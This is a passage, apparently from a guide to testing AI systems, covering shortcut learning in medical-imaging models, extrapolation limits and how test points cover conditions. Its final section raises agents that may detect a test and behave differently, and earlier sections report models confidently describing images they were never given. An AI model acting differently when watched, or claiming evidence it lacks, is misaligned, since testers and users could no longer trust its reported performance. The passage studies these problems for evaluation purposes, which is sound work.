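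D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. They trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images but differed much more on corrupted ones. Retraining a system with the same code and data may therefore change how it behaves outside the tested conditions, even if its test score stays the same.

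Some of the clearest early cases involved chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two training sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

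The researchers suspected that the network was partly recognising hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH ones, so ranking patients only by where their X-ray came from gave an AUC of 0.861. They showed that a network could identify the source of more than 99.9 percent of the images. They then tested their explanation by choosing training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both sources or ten times as common at one of them. With equal rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the two training sources. With unequal rates, its score on the training sources rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

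In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar problem in networks trained to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. The training images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections. The networks' AUC was about 0.99 on held-out images but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Maps of the pixels that influenced the output highlighted the edges of the images and the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between images changed the networks' outputs. A tester who varied the patient's age and the severity of the disease would not have thought to vary the markers.

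### Medical questions answered without the image

More recent models can answer many questions about medical images without seeing the images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on questions from *JAMA*.

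These questions also describe the patient, so a good doctor could answer some of them without the image. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered from the text alone. Guessing among the five options would score 20 percent on average. GPT-5 scored 66.3 percent with the image and 37.7 percent without it. GPT-4o scored 3.4 percent without it because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the right response.

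The researchers then replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When they had replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing. Its earlier advantage had depended on which options appeared together, which few people designing a test of medical vision would list as a factor.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found much the same in slightly later models. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. Some of that accuracy is luck, since guessing among five options gets about a fifth of the questions right. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions it beat every leading model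 and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The answers were therefore predictable from the text, although this doesn't prove that the larger models predicted them that way.

To measure vision alone, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent. The lower score understates the model's ability to use images. If three models guessed independently among five options, about half the questions would be answered correctly by at least one of them, so the filter removes many questions by chance. It also removes easy questions and keeps those on which the models' expectations mislead them, which may be why the score is below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend using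 the filtered scores only to compare models with one another.

Removing an image shows what a model does without it, but a model that can guess well may still use the image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested more directly whether models use the image. They asked whether a finding was present in an X-ray, then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. A system that read every image perfectly would change all its correct answers when the new patient had the opposite diagnosis and none when the diagnosis was the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed.

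| System | Opposite diagnosis | Same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 |

The first three systems use the image, but they keep about half of their initially correct answers when the image contradicts them. Mistral's answers change about as often when the diagnosis stays the same as when it changes, and LLaVA-Med answers yes to everything. An ordinary benchmark can hide these differences. In one set of questions, every finding was present, so always answering yes would have scored 100 percent, and a text-only model scored 91.8 percent. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent, while the systems scored between 50 and 73 percent.

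Whether a system uses an image can also depend on its other inputs. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-27B 14 questions about each of 3,199 X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with another, usually from the same patient. The swap changed 20.9 percent of the answers when the model had no written radiology report, but 4.3 percent when the original report was attached. Three other models showed the same pattern. Warning MedGemma that the report might be wrong had no detectable effect.

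Most of these answers should have stayed the same, because the finding in question differed between the two X-rays in only about a fifth of the trials. But with the report attached, answers changed no more often when the finding differed than when it did not. The labels come from written reports, so they are an imperfect guide to what the images show. In experimental design terms, the image and the report interact. A tester who measured the effect of the image without reports would overestimate it for a hospital that supplies them.

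### Orbits without gravity

A system can also use the right data in a way that works for one task and no other. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data.

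Newton's law explains such orbits by a force between the sun and the planet, which depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output this force, then searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple model that worked from the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself was not at fault.

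Three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also tested. Each received 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt did not identify the values as forces, so the experiment shows only that these models failed to apply Newton's law unprompted. It provides little evidence about whether they know the law.

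Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the transformer's failure was avoidable. The original network represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins and started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the positions during training, and varied how many past positions the network received. When it received only two, they could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), so it had in effect learned something like Newton's account of the solar system. When it received 100, they could read the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9) but could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, which is closer to Kepler's older, purely geometric account.

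These readings show what information a network contains, but not whether it uses that information. Still, the two networks learned from the same kind of orbits, and a design choice determined which account emerged. The network that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately, because a long series of positions averages out noise. A tester comparing scores would choose that network, and she would be right for undisturbed orbits. But if a collision knocked the planet onto a new path, the positions from before the collision would probably make that network's predictions wrong, while the other network would need only two positions from after the collision.

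### Does broader training remove shortcuts?

More varied training data can make a shortcut less useful. For example, grass is a worse guide to cows in a collection that includes cows on beaches. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides good evidence for this. It describes CLIP, an image-recognition system trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP and an older network both scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2 percent and the older network 25.2 percent. The older network had learned from ImageNet's own photographs and could rely on patterns peculiar to them.

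Newer and larger models also seem to use medical images somewhat better. Gu and colleagues found that performance under their stress tests improved modestly from one generation to the next. In *IMCBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations about skin conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 used the image most actively. When the researchers withheld the image, Claude became noticeably worse at handling uncertainty, while Nova 2 Lite and Llama 4 Maverick hardly changed. The researchers suggest that models with more capacity use images better.

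Larger models do not always follow images more closely. The largest system in the X-ray swaps, Mistral-Small-4-119B, followed the images far less than MedGemma-1.5-4B, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters. Asadi and colleagues asked models about images without supplying them, and on average the models confidently described the missing image more than 60 percent of the time. Some newer versions did so more often than their predecessors.

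Ahmed and colleagues had more success by changing what the training data varied. They paired each training question in turn with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trained the models to decline to answer in the last three cases. Before this training, the models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45 to 88 percent of the cases where they didn't. Afterwards they did so in 3 to 18 percent. The improvement carried over to a benchmark not used in training.

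As a side effect, the models sometimes refused to answer even when given the proper image. Across four training runs of one model, the rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25 percent. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray, which are the hardest to tell from the proper image. The improvement came from varying the image while keeping the question fixed, not from training the models on general examples of refusal. Zech and colleagues had similarly removed the advantage of recognising hospitals by making pneumonia equally common at both. In each case, the researchers already knew which correlation to break.

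### When is an overlooked regularity legitimate?

People sometimes miss regularities that are real and useful. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a network that could tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists had not known how to do this. A tester who allowed systems to use only the features experts use would reject such discoveries along with the shortcuts.

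The same defence applies to several of the systems described above. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues accept that whether a model should follow the written report depends on its task, and a radiologist's report may well be more reliable than the model's own reading of the X-ray. The defence is weaker for the benchmarks because, as Asadi and colleagues point out, their designers meant them to measure visual understanding, and a model that answers correctly from the text has not shown that ability.

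Even the hospital in the pneumonia study was evidence of illness, because a patient at Mount Sinai was far more likely to have pneumonia than one at the NIH. A doctor with no other information would take that into account. But knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor decide which of two Mount Sinai patients is ill, and the difference between Mount Sinai and the NIH doesn't help diagnose patients in Indiana.

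A regularity is therefore safe to use if something keeps it true wherever the system will operate. In the United States, a federal standard requires stop signs to be red, so a vehicle can reasonably treat the absence of red as evidence that there is no stop sign. The rule in the guidebook's example also depends on there being no other red objects near junctions, which no standard ensures.

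## When do results hold between and beyond the tested conditions?

Even if testers have found every factor that drives a system's behaviour, they have still measured its performance at only a few test points. The faster performance can change as those factors vary, the further performance between those points can depart from what they measured.

### How many test points are enough?

Rescale each factor so that its tested range runs from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two conditions be the largest difference between them on any single factor. In the camera test, near by day and far by night are then 1 apart. A vehicle at 2 km and dusk is 0.5 from all four test points, if dusk is halfway along the light scale. Now suppose that performance under conditions x and x′ never differs by more than L times the distance between them:

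|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

Here f(x) is the success rate under conditions x. To predict it everywhere to within an error of e, testers need a test point within e/L of every condition. Each test point then covers a cube with sides of length 2e/L. With d factors, filling the whole operational space with such cubes takes about

N = (L / 2e)^d

test points. If L = 1 and the testers will accept an error of 5 percentage points (e = 0.05), they need ten points per factor. That makes 1,000 points for three factors and 10 billion for ten. At ten minutes a trial, 10 billion trials would take about 190,000 years, and measuring a success rate takes many trials at each point. A cleverer arrangement would not help, because fewer cubes could not fill the space.

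Setting L = 1 is also fairly optimistic, because it means the success rate can't fall from 100 percent to zero over less than a factor's full range. If it can fall that far over a tenth of the range, L is 10, and three factors require a million points.

For a black-box system, L is unknown, and trials can give a lower bound on it but not an upper bound. The camera system's detection rate was 0.96 at near-day and 0.80 at far-night, so L is at least 0.16. The table shows what the four results imply about 2 km and dusk under different assumptions, treating the measured rates as exact.

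| Assumed L | Possible detection rate at 2 km and dusk |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 71% to 100% |
| 2 | 0% to 100% |

The trials are the same in every row. If L is as small as the data allow, the rate at dusk must be the 88 percent that the fitted model predicted, but if L is 2, the four test points don't limit the rate at all.

Aerodynamics gives aircraft engineers some idea of how steeply performance can change, and where. Someone with access to a neural network's weights can calculate an upper limit on how fast its outputs change as individual pixels change, but the limit is usually far too high to be useful. It also cannot be converted into a limit on how fast the outputs change with range or light.

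Averages tend to change more smoothly than single decisions. For a particular vehicle and background, one extra metre of distance may change whether a system reports the vehicle. The distance at which this happens varies with the vehicle and background, so the average detection rate declines gradually. Testers can therefore interpolate an average more safely than they can predict what the system will do on one occasion.

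### Curves that come with an uncertainty

The camera testers assumed straight lines between their test points, but they could have estimated the shape of the curve from the data instead. Miller recommends Gaussian-process interpolation for simulations that have a continuous output and always give the same output for the same input. In his example, analysts spread 300 runs of a paper aeroplane simulation over launch speed, launch angle and three designs of plane. The flight distances formed a surface with ridges and several peaks. The fitted surface passed through the simulated results, and the method also estimated the uncertainty at every untested setting.

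The method assumes that performance is similar under similar conditions. A common way to express this is to set the covariance between the results at two conditions a distance r apart to

k(r) = σ² exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

where σ is how much performance typically varies around its average and ℓ, the length scale, is roughly how far conditions must change before performance can change much. Let y be the list of test results, measured as deviations from the average. Let K hold the covariances among the test points, and k\* those between the test points and a new condition. If the results contain no random error, then at the new condition

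prediction = k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance = σ² − k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ k\*

The results y appear in the first formula but not in the second. So once the analyst has fixed σ and ℓ, the stated uncertainty depends only on those settings and on where the test points lie, and would be the same even if every trial had failed.

The uncertainty of a prediction depends heavily on the settings. Suppose there is only one factor, tested at both ends of its range, and σ is 10 percentage points. Halfway between the ends, the standard deviation of the prediction is 1.7 percentage points if ℓ is 1, and 9.8 if ℓ is 0.25. The two test results provide almost no evidence about which value of ℓ is right.

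Analysts usually estimate σ and ℓ from the results, so erratic results widen the stated uncertainty. But a factor that stays constant throughout a test doesn't make the results erratic. The car's testers might run hundreds of trials at different speeds and angles of approach, always at road edges with a kerb. If the car nearly always turns back, the analysts will estimate a smooth curve with little uncertainty. A cliff approached at the same speed and angle has the same coordinates as a kerb, so the method predicts the same high success rate there, with the same narrow interval.

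Miller also advises analysts to check their predictions against runs they did not use to fit the curve. This can reveal that the curve has the wrong shape, but it can't reveal a missing factor if the extra runs also hold that factor constant. This is one reason Miller insists that testers need live data before they can trust a simulation.

### Small changes, different answers

A small change to a neural network's input can abruptly change its answer. The best-known early evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After they changed every pixel by an amount too small to see, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

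The researchers used the network's own weights to choose which way to change each pixel. Random changes of the same size rarely have such an effect. Adversarial examples therefore prove that performance can change sharply close to ordinary images, but not that a system will often encounter such images unless an adversary is looking for them.

Language models have proved sensitive to changes that weren't designed to cause errors. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the spacing and punctuation between parts of a question, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues found that models did worse on school arithmetic problems when only the numbers changed. Both studies tested models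 that are now old, and current models are much better at mathematics.

More recent measurements suggest that the problem persists but has become less visible in average scores. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording questions without changing their meaning has only a modest effect on a model's overall accuracy, but changes many of its individual answers. For example, suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right in both the original wording and a new one. It might have answered 60 correctly both times, 20 only in the original wording, and the other 20 only in the new one. Its accuracy would be the same, but 40 of the 100 questions would have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

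The average may be all that matters to a company that will ask the model thousands of questions, but a doctor with one question about one patient needs to know whether rewording the question would change the answer. The paper also reports a partial remedy: have the model rephrase the question and combine its answers to the different versions.

Testers can make wording a factor in the test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a procedure for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Another language model rewrites each instruction at one of four strengths. The mildest swaps synonyms, changes the formality or turns active sentences into passive ones. Testers can sample phrasings this way and compare results across the levels, but they can't interpolate between phrasings, because the levels aren't distances and nobody can say how far apart two phrasings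 are in a way that would give L a meaning.

The choice of response measure also matters, because a coarse measure can miss a large drop in performance. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models as agents on multi-step scientific work. When the researchers tampered with the data and statistical evidence, the models' accuracy scores fell by 34 to 53 percentage points, but their scores for progress through the task fell by less than 4. A tester who measured only progress would have seen almost no effect. The tampering changed the evidence itself, not just its presentation, so a careful human scientist might also have gone wrong, though ideally they would have stopped to question the data.

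### Are sudden failures discontinuities?

Testers of military systems disagree about how to interpret a sudden change in performance. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue that the standard approach can't handle such changes. They treat each combination of a system's inputs, memory contents, mission and available actions as a separate state. Complex systems have too many states for testers to try even a representative sample, and their responses are too complex and nonlinear for designed experiments to guarantee that the test points cover them adequately. Simple systems don't have this problem. Anti-lock brakes, for example, compare an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold.

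On this view, testers should actively look for areas where the system fails. Sparrow and colleagues also want instruments inside the system, so that testers can tell whether a failure began in its perception, its reasoning or its choice of action. They mention two crashes in which Teslas on "auto-pilot" hit stationary fire trucks at 60 mph. The crashes alone did not show whether the cause was faulty hardware, a software defect or a deliberate design choice. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) likewise conclude that good performance in a limited set of scenarios is not enough to validate a system's decisions.

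Porter and colleagues cite both papers and accept that systems will surprise their testers, but they think testers are mostly looking for the wrong thing. They think a neural network, like the car at the cliff, has probably processed the surprising case in the same way as all the others, and that the testers had the wrong decision model. They advise testers to look for places where their own predictions fail, whether or not the system performs badly there.

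The two views lead to different tests. Suppose a drone recognises 95 percent of trucks when its camera looks down at 40 degrees, but only 30 percent at 50 degrees. A tester who regards this as a discontinuity would run more trials between 40 and 50 degrees to find where the failures start, look for similar drops elsewhere, and perhaps forbid steep angles. A tester who follows Porter and colleagues would ask what else changed. If the trucks' shadows were visible only at shallow angles, the drone may have been recognising shadows. If so, it should also fail at 20 degrees on an overcast day. A few trials under cloud would show whether it does, but the first tester would have had no reason to run them.

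Porter and colleagues would treat an unexpected success the same way. If the drone recognised trucks at night much more often than predicted, it must be using information that the testers hadn't considered, and that information might be missing in the next place it operates. Commanders can also plan around poor performance if they know when to expect it.

Part of the argument for this view is weak. Porter and colleagues point out that neural networks can commonly approximate any continuous function, but a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep. The network's label for the panda image changed to "gibbon" without any change in how the network processed images. Even a tester with a perfect account of that network would have had to describe a pattern across thousands of pixels that no person can see, so the change in label was, for practical purposes, a discontinuity.

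Still, researchers investigating the failures of learned systems have often found an ordinary cause, such as the hospital markers on X-rays. It makes sense to look for an explanation first, because a correct one predicts failures in places the tester hasn't searched. If no explanation survives testing, the best the tester can do is map the failures. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, since Sparrow and colleagues say that testers can't establish dependability from black-box tests and overall mission results alone.

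### Almost everything is extrapolation

When a test varies two factors, each tested condition can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. A rubber band stretched around the points encloses an area called the convex hull, and a new condition lies between the tested ones if it falls inside that area. The same idea extends to any number of dimensions. By a common definition, predicting inside the hull is interpolation and predicting outside it is extrapolation.

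The definition stops being useful in many dimensions. Suppose 100 test points have random values on 100 independent factors. For any one factor, the chance that a new random condition falls outside the range of the earlier values is 2 in 101, or about 2 percent. The chance that this happens on at least one of the 100 factors is 86 percent. Even a condition within every range can be outside the hull, because the hull leaves out the corners of the box that the ranges form.

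Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier points if

N > 2^(d/2) / d

and almost certainly outside if N is smaller. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. The images in their ImageNet experiments consist of 150,528 numbers each, and the threshold for that many dimensions has more than 22,000 digits. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had already noted that checking the hull becomes pointless once the dimensions outnumber the observations.

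Balestriero and colleagues show that new images can fall outside the region spanned by earlier ones even if far fewer numbers could describe them. This can happen if real photographs occupy a small but curved part of the space of possible images. For example, a single number, the angle, is enough to locate any point on a circle, yet every new point on the circle lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier ones.

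The hull might be more meaningful in the features a network has learned than in raw pixels, so the researchers used a network already trained on ImageNet that describes each image with 512 features. They picked some of these features at random and measured what share of test images lay inside the hull of about a million training images. The share was 90 percent with 10 features, 26 percent with 20, and 1 percent with 30.

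The network works well on images of this kind, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a system will succeed. They are right that it is no cause for alarm by itself. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the related point that high-dimensional learning requires extrapolation even when the training and test data come from the same source. So a developer can't reassure testers by saying that new inputs will lie "within the training data", because they will almost never lie inside the hull. Being inside it wouldn't be much reassurance either, since an input there can still be unfamiliar. For example, the average of a photograph of a cat and one of a dog lies inside the hull of the two but looks unlike an ordinary photograph of either animal.

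An input's distance from the hull may be more informative. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that classifying images requires significant but limited extrapolation, even in a space of 64 features. The tester could also use only the features that drive the system's decisions. If there were ten of them, most new images might be inside the hull, and the exceptions might deserve attention. But the tester would first need to know which features matter, because a random ten would not work.

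### What networks do beyond their training range

The camera model's straight lines eventually predicted a detection rate above 100 percent. Simple neural networks can go wrong in a similar way. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks to reproduce mathematical functions, then tried inputs outside the training range. The networks were built from a common component called a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Along any direction away from the origin, the predictions almost immediately settled into a straight line (R² above 0.99). Xu and colleagues proved that this happens for an idealised, infinitely wide network with two layers, and observed it in ordinary networks of various sizes.

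Suppose such a network learns y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1. It can fit the curve closely within that range. If it then continues in a straight line at its slope at x = 1, it will predict 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9. The error keeps growing as x increases, and the results between −1 and 1 would not reveal it.

This can make a classifier falsely confident. A classifier gives each label a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If two scores follow different straight lines, the gap between them grows as the input moves further from the training data. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 88 percent, and a gap of 10 gives it more than 99.99 percent. A tester therefore can't assume that a system will become less certain in unfamiliar conditions.

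Networks can also extrapolate correctly. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function and extrapolates it correctly at any distance if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to only positive or only negative values, the errors outside the training range were much larger. They suggest that such gaps in the training data are one reason why misleading correlations do harm. If the training data show camels only in deserts, they contain no examples in the direction of a camel on grass.

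For functions that aren't straight lines, it helped to build the right kind of curve into the network. Networks built with the function tanh could extrapolate tanh, provided that the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. Networks with a structure suited to the task correctly found shortest paths in larger graphs than any they had trained on. Making these choices required understanding the task. A flexible network can fit the data within the training range with or without them, so a test confined to that range may not distinguish a network that will extrapolate correctly from one that won't. These experiments used small networks and simple problems, so they don't show how a large language model will behave outside its training data.

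### Do good scores predict good scores elsewhere?

A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of conditions in testing or training and the mix in use. If systems that score well in familiar conditions have usually scored well in unfamiliar ones, an ordinary test score may be enough to predict performance after such a shift, without any theory.

There is good evidence from image recognition that the ranking of models can hold under new conditions even when their accuracy falls. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined many more models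 and kinds of shift in the data. When they plotted each model's accuracy before the shift against its accuracy after it, on suitably adjusted scales, the points often fell close to a straight line.

To use such a line, testers need results for other systems in the new conditions, so the developers of the first vehicle to operate in a new environment don't have one. The pattern also has exceptions. John Miller and colleagues found weaker relationships for some artificial distortions and for images of tissue from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported real datasets on which models that scored higher before a shift scored lower after it. CLIP and the older network that matched it on ImageNet differed by 35 percentage points on sketches. Scores seem to predict best among systems that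 learned in similar ways from similar data, but a tester of a black-box system may not know how it learned or from what data.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how language models would do on unfamiliar tasks by measuring what each question requires. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. A nineteenth score measured how hard each answer was to guess.

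In the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the scales to explain some puzzling scores. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 90.5, 61.8, 59.1 and 13.3 percent on four benchmarks that supposedly all measured mathematical reasoning. The first benchmark made low demands on reasoning and the fourth made high ones. The third required less reasoning than the second but also required scientific knowledge. Anyone who treated "mathematical reasoning" as a single factor and extrapolated from the first score would have badly overestimated the fourth.

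Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models. Each statistical model took a question's 19 numbers and estimated the probability that its language model would answer correctly. The researchers compared these predictions with those from two methods that used the question's text. One was a language model they trained further for this purpose, and the other used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table shows the average AUC, the measure used earlier for X-rays. Here it measures how well the predictions rank questions the language model got right above those it got wrong (0.5 for guessing).

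| Basis of prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The choice of prediction method makes little difference on familiar tasks, but on new benchmarks, predictions based on word embeddings are no better than guessing, while those based on demand levels keep much of their predictive power. The embeddings probably let the statistical model rely on the subject or style of a question, which predicted success on the old benchmarks but not on the new ones. The demand levels come closer to describing why a model fails. The probabilities estimated from them were also fairly accurate on new benchmarks, with an average calibration error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

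An AUC of 0.75 still means that the predictions rank one pair in four in the wrong order. The decline was also steeper for some of the stronger systems. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. A summary on Microsoft's *ADeLe* page reports about 88 percent "accuracy" on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be GPT-4o's AUC on familiar tasks, and AUC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct.

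Zhou and colleagues blame the decline mainly on gaps in their data. The 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, and few of the questions are hard enough to challenge the best models. Zhou and colleagues expect predictions for new benchmarks to become as good as those for familiar ones once the data cover the space of demands efficiently, but they haven't shown this. Complete coverage is impractical because one question for every combination of levels would require 6¹⁹ questions, or about 609 trillion, by the calculation in their supplement. They also list sensitivity to prompt wording among the sources of error that better scales could not remove.

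The scales cover only language tasks, so they cannot yet be applied to a camera system or a car. Later researchers have mostly used them for other purposes. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recalibrates the levels using people's success rates, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the rated questions to study models' tendencies as well as their capabilities.

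*Beyond the high score* (2025) tested the general idea more closely, using a different set of demands to predict the performance of systems made up of several interacting agents. For most of the systems, the demands gave better predictions than assuming an average score. For several others they predicted little, either because they were the wrong demands or because something unmeasured affected the results. The researchers then analysed the abilities of only those systems for which the demands explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores, which excluded the systems that were hardest to predict.

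## What if the system chooses its own inputs or notices that it is being tested?

The camera testers decided what the camera would see in each trial. Testers of an AI agent have less control. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools, keep a memory and work through a task in many steps. It chooses some of its own input as it goes, and it may also detect signs that a trial is a test and behave differently because of them.

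Established test methods weren't designed for systems that choose their own inputs or notice that they are being tested. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices from public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and identified eight assumptions behind them about the system under test. For example, testers assume that they can specify the inputs when they design the test, that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, and that results stay valid until someone formally changes the system.

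Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight. They admit that they inferred this mostly from the properties of agents and the descriptions of the methods, because most of the literature predates the agents and nobody has tested the claim empirically. Classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. The review therefore explains how a test of an agent can mislead, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

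### When the agent picks its sources

In one of the review's scenarios, an agent tracks the ships around a naval task group. It can query radar, aircraft, acoustic sensors and allied reports, and it decides which of them will best fill the gaps in its information. If it consults different sources under different test conditions, changing the condition also changes the inputs, so testers can't attribute a difference in outcome to the condition alone.

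Suppose the testers jam the radar in randomly chosen trials and score each trial on whether the agent identifies a ship correctly. To keep the example simple, the agent uses either radar or allied reports in each trial. The numbers are invented.

| | Success with radar | Success with allied reports | Share of trials using radar | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar clear | 95% | 90% | 90% | 94.5% |
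| Radar jammed | 50% | 90% | 20% | 82% |

Jamming lowers the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. It does so along two paths: it makes the radar data worse, and it makes the agent switch to allied reports. Let x be 1 for jammed and 0 for clear, let R(x) be what the agent reads under condition x, and let Y(x, r) be the outcome under condition x when it reads r. The trials identify the total effect,

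E[Y(1, R(1))] − E[Y(0, R(0))]

which has the same form as the effect of surgery averaged over surgeons. The estimate is sound as long as the testers randomise the jamming and no trial affects another. But here the system under test chooses the "surgeon", and its choice depends on the treatment.

The total effect carries over to a new operation only if the agent makes similar choices there and finds equally good information. Suppose the allied reports in the next operation are hours old, so the agent succeeds only 40 percent of the time when it relies on them. Its overall success rate is 89.5 percent with clear radar and 42 percent with jammed radar. Jamming therefore lowers the success rate by 47.5 percentage points instead of 12.5, although the jamming and the agent's software are the same. Reweighting the results by source, as in the transport formula for age groups, would not have predicted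 this. That formula requires a variable that the treatment does not affect, but jamming changes which source the agent uses, and the allied reports are also less reliable than they were before.

Comparing the jammed trials in which the agent used radar with those in which it used allied reports may not separate the two paths, because nobody randomised the choice of source. If the agent turns to allied reports when a ship is hard to identify, the comparison mixes up the quality of the source with how hard the ship is to identify.

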